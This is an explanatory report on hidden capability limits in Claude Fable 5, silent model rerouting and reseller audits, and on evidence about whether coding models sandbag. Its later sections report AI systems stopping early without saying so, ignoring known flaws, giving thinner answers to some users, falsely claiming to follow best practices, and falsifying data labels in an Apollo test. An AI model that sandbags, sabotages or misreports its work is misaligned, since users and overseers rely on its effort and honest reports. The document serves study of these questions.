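Readers of the essay disagreed about how long the secrecy would have lasted. One thought a Chinese lab would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that someone who had never seen Mythos do AI research at full strength would have nothing to compare the answers with. A well-equipped lab could at least have run the same jobs on Opus 4.8 and looked for cases where the newer model was no better. Most ordinary users would not have run that comparison, so the weakening may have been hidden most effectively from the people Anthropic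 was least worried about.

### False positives that nobody can report

Users could complain about Claude's earlier safeguards because they saw the refusals. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, those complaints made the classifiers more accurate over time. A hidden limit cuts off this feedback. The developer can still review a sample of flagged requests, but it has to recognise its mistakes without hearing from the user, who knows what the work was for. The essay adds that hidden limits could gradually spread to more subjects. Users might notice that the model had become worse at something but be unable to tell whether the cause was a wider restriction or an ordinary decline.

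It was also unclear which work would trigger the limits. Research on AI safety often involves training models or studying their internals, using much the same code as commercial development. The essay describes friends in safety research who could not tell whether their projects would be affected, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Ready had trained a ranking model for a small travel app and saw no clear line between that and the work on Anthropic's list. The phrase "frontier LLM development" probably excluded the travel app, but only Anthropic knew what its classifier would do.

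### Failed experiments and wider distrust

Hidden limits are especially damaging in research because researchers treat a failed experiment as evidence against the idea being tested. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to code an idea for training models more cheaply. The code runs, the new method does no better than the old one, and the researcher drops the idea. If a hidden limit was active, a good idea may have failed because the code was mediocre. Ready describes the same problem for product developers, who can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a restriction had applied.

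The chance that the limit caused a failure depends heavily on the user. As a rough estimate, if Fable 5 fails at one in ten hard machine-learning tasks without the limit and at all of them when the limit is active, the limit causes about 0.3% of failures for a user whose requests are limited at the average rate of 0.03%. For a user at the 30% rate worked out above, it causes about 81%. Most programmers would therefore have been wrong to blame the limit for a bad result. But users did not know which group they were in, and anyone working with machine learning had some reason to wonder whether the limit had affected them.

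Critics who soon called the policy "sabotage" went beyond the evidence. According to the card, Claude would "still respond helpfully", and nobody has shown that the limits inserted bugs or even identified a particular request that they weakened. Such a case would have been hard to find, since outside tests have little chance of catching a limit this rare. But plausible code that performs badly can mislead the researcher with the failed experiment as much as code with a planted bug can.

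### Commercial self-interest

Anthropic would gain commercially from slowing its rivals, whatever its other motives. Goldman (2026) notes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing little more than a week before the release. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research while hampering everyone else's. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project on AI for science, warned that the policy would also slow medical research that depends on AI.

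Howard's objection applies to visible limits as well, and the reversal did not answer it. The safety argument depends on Anthropic's safeguards being better than its competitors', which is Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic's documents also mix safety and commercial motives. Section 1.5 of the system card discusses risk at length, while section 7.6 calls the same measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's page for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, attributes the restriction to the company's commercial terms, which forbid helping competing models. This does not show that the safety concern was insincere, since a company can have both reasons, and here both supported the same policy.

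### The missing paragraph in the launch announcement

Many more people read a launch announcement than a 319-page system card. Anthropic's announcement introduced its list with "The following are the areas covered by the classifiers", and work on frontier models was not on it. The promise to inform users covered only the listed subjects, so it was literally true, but a reader would still have concluded that Fable 5 had no silent restrictions. The announcement also said that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. That description included sessions with a hidden limit, because they had no fallback either, even though Anthropic had deliberately limited the model in them.

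The essay calls the omission "quite misleading", which seems fair. Anthropic had told the public in general terms that the practice existed, which is better than concealing it. But most people who might be affected would have had to learn about it from someone else.

### The reversal

The backlash began within hours of the release. According to Goldman, it included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who usually don't. By June 11, Anthropic had told Fortune and Wired that it would make the safeguards visible. The company apologised and said in its statement, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Its developer account announced that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, with a notice each time.

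Anthropic also revised the system card and noted in a list of changes at the front that an earlier version described different safeguards. The new section 1.5 keeps the concern about accelerating other developers but drops the three methods and the estimates of how many users the limits would affect. Willison welcomed the end of the invisible limits but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of restriction entirely, which Anthropic did not do.

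When a classifier flags a request as frontier model development, what users now see depends on how they reach the model. The table combines the developer page with Anthropic's help article for app users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| How the user reaches Fable | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps and Claude Code, default setting | Claude Opus 5 answers | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered |
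| The same, with automatic switching off | The conversation pauses | A choice between editing the message and sending it to another model |
| API, default setting | The model gives no answer | A refusal with the category "frontier_llm" |
| API, with fallback set up | Another Claude model answers | The name of that model in the response |

One flagged message can affect a long stretch of coding. After a switch in the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses name the model but lack the marker that announces a handover, so a program that looks only for the marker will miss them.

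The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. A coding agent might trigger one by opening a file the programmer never mentioned. Programmers also can't resolve the uncertainty by asking for the model's full reasoning, because Anthropic blocks attempts to extract it and offers no fallback.

### What the visible limits cost

Anthropic had warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false positives, and the developer page still says that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the safeguards. One commenter on the essay had already been moved to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to check, and try to fix, possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, a task that had little to do with building a frontier model. The commenter said the work was high quality and that they would not have known about the switch without the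 notice.

False positives can cost users money as well as lower the quality of the answers they get. Anthropic charges for requests blocked as frontier model development, even when the model produces no output, to discourage large-scale probing of the safeguards. A user whose harmless request sets off the classifier pays the same as someone testing it. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 200,000 uncached tokens of code and history would cost $2, plus the charge for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 describes the same charges, so the classifier is no longer limited to Fable.

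Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that, as of September 2026, this category has one of the lowest false-positive rates. It does not publish the rates, though this one may be low because the list of restricted tasks is short and specialised. Without a public figure to compare with the original estimate of 0.03% of traffic, it is unclear how many more people the visible version affects.

The biology safeguards show how broad a visible limit can be when a developer is in a hurry. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Biologists had two months of unnecessary fallbacks, but they could see them and complain.

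### The model's own objections

According to Section 7.6 of the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" in running copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic compares this to the "answer thrashing" it had seen in an earlier model, which went back and forth between answers. Engineers then looked for distress in the model's output and with probes, which are detectors trained on its activations, and found no increase in the released version.

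Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised concerns. According to the card, Anthropic had resolved the central ones before the launch, but the card doesn't list them, so readers can't tell whether the model objected to the secrecy, the interference with its reasoning or something else. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback to the original limits but still has some concerns about it.

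These interviews are self-reports, and the same card describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its own. Its answers repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check them against evidence of its internal states. The reasoning failures are firmer evidence because engineers could observe them directly. They suggest that weakening a model on one subject while it runs can disrupt its reasoning in general, not just remove some expertise. A developer might have to test a hidden limit carefully to keep it from becoming obvious.

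The essay also quotes Fable 5, which called a refusal honest and said that silent weakening damaged trust well beyond the targeted requests. But it also called a narrow, publicly disclosed limit "defensible" and said it worried more about the precedent. Fable 5 had first searched the web and found articles about the controversy. The essay acknowledges that these probably influenced the model's opinion, so the exchange is better evidence of the arguments in circulation than of any settled view of the model's.

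### Whether anyone has done it since

No developer is publicly known to have adopted a similar hidden limit between June and early December 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, fallbacks are always visible. OpenAI has rerouted some Codex requests to a different model, but that is a fallback, not a weakening of the model the user chose.

The public record can't rule out limits that a developer never announced. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed the Fable 5 policy was the first silent intervention of this kind that Anthropic had announced. Any developer can also train a model to be less helpful on certain subjects, and the user gets no notice when that training affects an answer. The Fable 5 policy became a scandal because Anthropic described it in the system card and a few people read the card closely. The reaction might lead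 another company to avoid hidden limits, or to use them without disclosing them.

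## How often does a different model answer from the one named?

Nobody outside the largest developers knows how often this happens in those companies' own products. OpenAI has acknowledged two cases in which it moved users' requests to a model they had not picked, but its announcements did not include an exact rate for either. Resellers are easier to study because an auditor can compare what they sell with the official service. Three audits from 2026 raised doubts about 25% to 46% of the services or endpoints they sampled, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. However, none of the samples was random, and an endpoint can fail such a test even when it runs the right model.

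### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, a rating that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users, explains that OpenAI uses classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity and sends high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

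OpenAI had announced its cyber safeguards on launch day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), but the Codex software did not at first tell users when their requests went to a different model. One subscriber worked out on February 12 that this had happened to them and described it on the forum Hacker News in *Ask HN* (2026). Codex had worked normally since the morning, then suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and checked the "model" field, which OpenAI's servers fill in with each response. It contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", a version of GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The writer of a later message in the thread complained that the problem had come back even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

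The field gave this user firm evidence only because OpenAI's servers reported the switch accurately. A reseller can put any name in that field. The case also can't show how many other people got answers from GPT-5.2 without noticing.

Some of the people OpenAI rerouted had done nothing suspicious. A commenter in a Hacker News thread that usefulposter started wrote that a bug had flagged users by mistake, that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, and that most of those users did not need to do anything. OpenAI acknowledges on its page that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It asks users to report these cases but does not say how often they happen.

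The checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a programmer flagged by mistake could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary work too. Individuals could regain access by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access program. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases.

For customers who used the model through the API, OpenAI could instead temporarily revoke access, according to a passage quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Their requests would then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". An error that stops a program from working is easier to notice than what Codex subscribers got, which was a working answer from a weaker model. One participant in the thread also suspected OpenAI of testing different Codex models on users without telling them, but offered no evidence.

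OpenAI first added a rerouting notice to a test version of the Codex command-line tool and promised to add it to all versions within days. Requests were still wrongly flagged after that. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post from April 2026, collects reports from users on the code-hosting site GitHub. One was tidying up a user interface, another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. According to the post, the fallback also applied to people who had chosen GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. If so, a wrong flag affected them more, because the gap between the fallback model and the one they had selected was larger. A banner quoted in the post warns of possible cybersecurity risk and adds "Responses may take longer", but doesn't mention another model.

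In another complaint, posted on OpenAI's forum in July 2026 as *Model Handoff Loop & MCP Bypass on gpt-5.6-terra*, eric.severson1 described Codex silently handing work from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-5.6 Sol without changing the settings shown for the conversation. A reply asked for logs and whether the problem still occurred. OpenAI has not confirmed this report.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

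OpenAI had already rerouted ChatGPT users in September 2025, for a different safety reason. It said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to September 27, when technical data from ChatGPT revealed an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

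Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the new system the next day. The Decoder reported that the system switched models for single messages and that users would learn of a switch only if they asked. It also pointed out that the system now covered "sensitive or emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later listed the rerouting among the company's safety measures.

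This case did not involve coding, and saving money is an unlikely motive because reasoning adds to the cost of an answer. As in the Codex case, OpenAI had described a policy in general terms, and users had to find out from technical records that it applied to them.

### The shadow API study

Resellers have a more obvious financial motive for substituting models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs". These services use the reseller's own credentials to sell access to well-known models in places where the developer does not offer it, and they do not disclose where requests go. The definition excludes official cloud partners, such as Microsoft's Azure, and OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

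The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these shadow APIs and identified 17 services used in 187 research papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down by the time of writing.

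From September to December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of these services, labelled A, E and H, which they chose for their popularity, public access and range of models. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The researchers checked the models' identities mainly by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with profiles of known models.

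At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the answers were closest to the profile of a different model. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but their answers were more than 1.25 times as far from its profile as the official model's were. The other ten passed. These are the 11 mismatches:

| Model sold | Reseller | Closest match | How the match compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Far smaller open model |
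| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Far smaller open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Same family, without the reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Older version |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer version |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger model |

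In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one on sale, so the 45.83% figure is not the share of customers who got a cheaper substitute. A reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to serve GPT-4o to someone paying for GPT-4o-mini. The test may have confused closely related models, or the reseller may have served whichever model it had access to. Service A could still have profited from Gemini 2.0 Flash, since it charged about seven times the model's official price.

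The GPT-5 result is the most striking but also one of the least certain. Service A charged the full official price for GPT-5, so replacing it with a model as small as GLM-4-9B would be very profitable. Yet on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two suspect endpoints scored only 2.2 to 7.8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a 9-billion-parameter model should have scored much lower, and suggest that a substitute can score close to the original on standard tests.

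A mistaken match seems more likely. The answers were not very close to GLM-4-9B either, with distances of 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own profile. A second test, which compares the overall distribution of answers, also found that both endpoints differed from the official service. They were probably serving something different, but it could have been another strong model or GPT-5 with altered settings.

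To measure how often their tests were wrong, the researchers built six endpoints, three serving the named model and three serving a substitute. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints that all served the named model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain the 11 that were flagged. But the trial left out some of the easily confused pairs in the table, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

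### Where the resellers lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also compared scores on mathematics, science, medicine and law. On the mathematics and science tests, service E averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official models, H 6.46 and A 9.81. The worst results came from tasks that need long reasoning. On AIME 2025, service A's DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points below the official version, which fits the fingerprint of a non-reasoning model.

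The largest accuracy losses came from three resellers' endpoints whose fingerprints matched the correct model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although reseller A's was among the endpoints with a large deviation. The official model answered 83.82% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a medical exam, while the resellers' versions averaged 36.95%. On a legal test, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official model.

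The researchers guess that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money, but they also mention wrong settings, shortened inputs and hidden changes to the prompt as possible causes. Three separate services produced almost the same score, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier. A customer who had checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

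A substitute can also score close to the real model on one test and well below it on another. In the researchers' tests, Qwen2.5-7B, the suspected stand-in for GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On the mathematics problems, it scored 3.33% against 14.44%. Someone who gave both models easy work might see no difference.

Across all 24 endpoints, neither a mismatched identity nor price predicted a loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that price is no guide to quality, but that is too strong, because with 24 endpoints and a few extreme results, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. When they excluded the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, a mismatch was associated with an extra accuracy loss of about 7.7 points, which was borderline statistically significant.

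None of the tests involved writing software, so the study does not measure how much a programmer would lose. It covers three of the 17 services over four months, and resellers often change their suppliers. The percentages count endpoints rather than requests, so a suspect endpoint with many users counts the same as one with none.

### Later audits of resellers

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 28 endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven (25%) as inconsistent with their official references. Most of the seven were sold as premium proprietary models, where a reseller has the most to gain from a swap. In controlled trials, the same method caught all 155 plausible substitutions and flagged none of the 16 unchanged endpoints. Real services are less controlled because they may add their own instructions.

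*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, then sent them to both the resellers and the developers. Seven of the ten low-price resellers had at least one model whose accuracy differed enough from the official version's to be flagged, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At one low-price service, the supposed Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official one.

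This suggests that a low price is a warning sign, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and the researchers enlarged the sample after a pilot of cheap services. Three of the ten cheap services passed the first round. One service that charged the official price passed at first, but less than three weeks later its version of GPT-6 Astra gave much worse answers.

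That change is some of the best evidence of a swap. The service sometimes responded that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. This fits a partial swap to an older model, although Wu and colleagues could not identify which one.

Thirty-five combinations of reseller and model were tested again after 11 to 18 days. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time, two failed only the second time, and 19 passed both times. Some of the changes were probably noise around the threshold, but others were large, so a customer who tests a reseller once can't assume that the result will last.

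Something other than a change of model can also cause a flag. One suspect reseller of Opus 5 appeared to wrap each request in a coding tool's instructions, and reported about 59,500 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. That much extra text could change the answers even if the model was the same. In an early pilot, Opus scores rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

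The test also misses some substitutions. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that sends some GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative. The test flagged the reseller only 4% of the time when Luna handled a quarter of the requests, and 77.7% of the time when Luna handled half. The number of resellers flagged could therefore be higher or lower than the number that substitute models.

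### Developers' own services and coding tools

None of these audits shows how often OpenAI, Anthropic or Google substitutes models in its own products. Resellers have different incentives and may not control which model their supplier runs. The researchers also used the developers' official APIs as the standard of comparison, so if a developer had served the wrong model there, they would have treated its answers as correct. Wu and colleagues found that the official models' scores varied by only a few points between collections, which makes a large swap during those weeks less likely. But they tested the API with short questions, not Codex or Claude Code on long jobs.

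*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they disclose about changes after release. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on its servers was the one in its safety evaluations. Six of the nine also had terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage people from testing. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure routing, because they found no company whose API responses disclose it. The "model" field in the Codex logs did reveal one rerouting, but OpenAI supplied that label and the subscriber could not check it independently.

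Companies also deliberately keep some names the same while changing the model behind them. All nine companies offer dated or versioned names, but many also offer an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the company currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several generations of models. This was not deception, because DeepSeek recorded upgrades in its changelog, but a coding tool that uses an alias can switch models without any change to its settings. Only two of the nine companies published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to.

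A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in startups, first in September 2025 and again a year later. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired and one was no longer available through the same service. The remaining model still favored founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. A new safety filter or default setting could have caused this even if the underlying model was the same. Facchini also found that developers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and had missed their own deadline in both cases that could be checked.

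In October 2026, researchers testing AI agents for the benchmark *DataSense-Bench* (2026) accidentally found a mismatch in Google's own coding tool, Gemini CLI. They requested "gemini-3.8-flash", but the token records named Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model that had answered, with another Gemini model as a helper. The researchers listed the results under Gemini 3.5 Flash. An alias pointing to an older version or a restriction on the account might explain the mismatch. One case isn't enough to estimate how common such mismatches are, but it shows that people who keep records of a coding tool's output can sometimes catch them.

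Code editors that work with several developers' models add another point at which a model is chosen. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (2026) placed 1,667 user comments about Cursor, an AI code editor, (11.3% of the total) in a category for models, routing and their capabilities. The category includes remarks about which models are available, so it measures interest in the subject rather than how often Cursor swaps models.

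When an editor selects the model automatically, the user hasn't named one, so strictly speaking there is no substitution. But the user may not know which model wrote a particular piece of code, and a run of worse answers could mean that the editor has switched to a cheaper model. No audit from 2026 appears to have measured which models these automatic settings select or how often the selection changes.

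## Do coding models hold back on their own?

There is little public evidence that models hold back on their own in ordinary coding. Models sometimes stop early, skip a check or give a less thorough answer in one context than in another, but researchers have rarely been able to show that a model did so on purpose. The clearest case of deliberately bad work comes from a simulated research task, in which two OpenAI models falsified data. Developers look for sandbagging before they release a model and report finding almost none, but their methods are better at detecting forbidden actions than at detecting reduced effort.

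### What would count as evidence

A good test keeps the model, the harness and the task the same, and changes only something that should not affect the quality of the work, such as who the user is, what is at stake or how the request is worded. If the model succeeds at rate *p*₀ with neutral wording and *p*₁ with the changed wording, the gap is:

G = p₀ − p₁

A gap well above zero rules out lack of ability, because the same model has done the same task better. But researchers have to repeat the task many times to be sure that the gap is real. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is:

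SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

If a programmer makes a request ten times politely and ten times rudely, and the model succeeds about half the time, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The programmer would need to see a gap of about 44 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 250 runs of each version, a gap of about 9 points would be enough.

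Even a reliable gap doesn't prove that the model held back on purpose. It may have inferred that the user wanted a shorter answer, or the added words may have distracted it. Researchers also need some sign of a decision, such as reasoning text in which the model chooses to do less. From weak to strong, the evidence can be graded like this:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
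|---|---|---|
| One poor answer | The attempt failed | Ability, chance and every cause outside the model |
| An early stop with tokens to spare | The model could have continued | Why it stopped, and whether continuing would have helped |
| Worse results in one context over many runs | The model had the ability | Whether it held back on purpose |
| The same, with signs of a decision to do worse | Sandbagging or sabotage | How often it happens outside the test |

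### Stopping early and cutting corners

Some users say that Claude works less well when they are rude to it or when the task is boring, but there appear to be no experiments on either.

Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Claude often guesses what code does instead of tracing it, especially when the code is messy or poorly documented. In its "lazy investigation" test for this corner-cutting, the model gets a codebase and must answer questions that look easy but require following function calls through several files. Mythos 5 got only one question wrong, about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a "toy" evaluation and warns that such short tests are less predictive of behavior in long sessions, where it most expects these failures.

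The test also can't distinguish a model that chose not to look further from one that didn't realise it needed to. Anthropic writes that there is "no bright line" between ignoring a mistake and missing it, but thinks ignoring becomes more likely as models get better at spotting errors.

Doing less can also be reasonable. In a related test, Anthropic gave models data-analysis scripts with planted flaws. One script counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 fixed it and told the user. Mythos 5 noticed the flaw but left it in place, warned that it skewed the results and offered a one-line fix. Some programmers would call that lazy, while others would be glad that the model left alone code they hadn't asked it to change.

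Anthropic also investigated why Mythos 5 stopped early, using a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. In one transcript, the model was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It made a single tool call, wrote that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The autoencoder's descriptions of this final message included "token budget exhaustion", although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens left. In another transcript, the model was working through a very long code optimisation session. As it decided to stop, the descriptions included "I'm tired and at risk of introducing bugs". The model's visible text did not mention either reason.

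The model clearly failed to follow instructions when it abandoned the search, but its motives are much less certain. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that its output shows which ideas the model associates with a situation, not that the model is acting on them. The talk of tiredness may echo what people write at the end of a long job. Automated detectors had picked out both transcripts as unusual, so the transcripts don't show how often this happens. The model may also have wrongly treated its token budget as nearly used up, which would be a mistake rather than sandbagging. Engineers could test this explanation by repeating the search with a reminder that plenty of tokens remained.

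### Do models work harder when they expect a grade?

Training rewards a model for work its graders approve of, so it might put in less effort when it doesn't expect anyone to grade the result. Anthropic studied this in a version of Mythos 5 other than the released one. In some coding training environments, the model's activations often suggested that it was treating the task as graded, even though its text rarely mentioned this. Anthropic found few such signs in coding transcripts from real use.

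Engineers then used steering vectors to suppress the model's internal signs that it was being graded. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. The steering mainly affected this presentation rather than the code or the approach to the problem. However, Anthropic did not measure the effects on code or approach, so a modest drop in code quality could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that the model was making its work look better for graders rather than holding back effort when it saw no sign of grading.

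### Political context and DeepSeek's code

The largest experiment on whether context affects code is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 coding tasks. It added details to the system prompt that had no bearing on the code, such as the kind of organisation it was for and where that organisation was based. Each model answered every task five times under each of 121 versions of the prompt, producing 30,250 answers. Another model rated how vulnerable the code was. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

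CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt had no added context, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. CrowdStrike ran the model's published weights directly, so a filter or fallback on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results.

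In one example, the model wrote secure code for handling PayPal payments. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the program and produced invalid PHP. It still claimed that it had followed PayPal's best practices. The first answer shows that the model could write secure code, but with only one pair of answers, the two may have differed by chance.

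CrowdStrike calls the overall increase for Tibet "almost 50%", but a rise from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. If each figure rests on 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in one or two of the roughly 120 altered prompts, but it would not explain why the worst results involved subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. However, CrowdStrike published neither the full results nor any correction for making so many comparisons, and it doesn't mention hiding the political context from the model that rated the code. Two other research groups have since tried and failed to reproduce the finding.

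CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content may have led it to associate these groups with negative qualities, which then affected unrelated work. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, where narrow training changes a model's behavior much more widely. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. If its suggestion is right, the insecure code was a side effect of training, and the model did not decide to write worse code.

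DeepSeek-R1's refusals look more deliberate. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its reasoning text included a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical question and a detailed plan. The answer was then a one-line refusal. The plan suggests that the model could have done much of the work, but this isn't sandbagging because the user can see the refusal.

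### Thinner answers for users with bad intentions

Another experiment tested ordinary models with prompts that gave them no strategic reason to underperform. Researchers wrote two versions of each of 494 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. Both asked the same medical question, but one implied that the user was a criminal or meant harm. In a simplified illustration, someone stressed about an exam gets advice covering six antidepressants, while someone stressed about a bank robbery they are planning gets advice covering four.

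The researchers ran each prompt four times and discarded refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics. The remaining answers to the "bad" users were still shorter, and they scored lower because they made fewer points, but the advice they contained was just as good. Open-weight models that other people had modified to stop them refusing showed a similar drop. The effects were small, and HealthBench is known to give long answers higher scores.

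When the models wrote literature reviews from memory, they tended to cite fewer papers for users with implied bad intentions, though not consistently, and were no more likely to invent papers. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, the implied bad intentions did not reduce the share of correct answers, although two Llama 3.1 models made more formatting errors. So the effect appeared only on tasks where the models could score higher by saying more.

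The researchers found no sign that models held back on coding tasks for some kinds of user. They asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B to write programs that train a neural network or statistical model, then ran the programs. The trained models were equally accurate whichever kind of user had asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro, working as an agent on a single prompt, also showed no difference. The researchers caution that these samples were small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

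The comparison makes it unlikely that the models gave weaker medical answers because they lacked the ability, but it doesn't show why they did. They might have partly refused without saying so, or guessed how much detail the user wanted, although the researchers tried to remove hints about that. If the models did hold back, it was probably to avoid helping someone dangerous. That motive differs from hiding an ability to escape restrictions, but in both cases the user would get a weaker answer without explanation.

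### Falsified data in a simulated research task

The strongest evidence of deliberately bad work comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's tests of a near-final version of the model. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. Apollo found no false labels in another 20,000 runs, where the prompts explained how inaccurate data could harm the models' welfare.

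If that explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 cases falling in the ordinary runs would have been about one in 129 million. Astra could therefore label the data correctly, and the wording of the prompt affected whether it did. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

This is sabotage rather than reduced effort, and it happened in a simulation rather than a customer's codebase. Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that it was being tested, including in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its highest effort level. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in these tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

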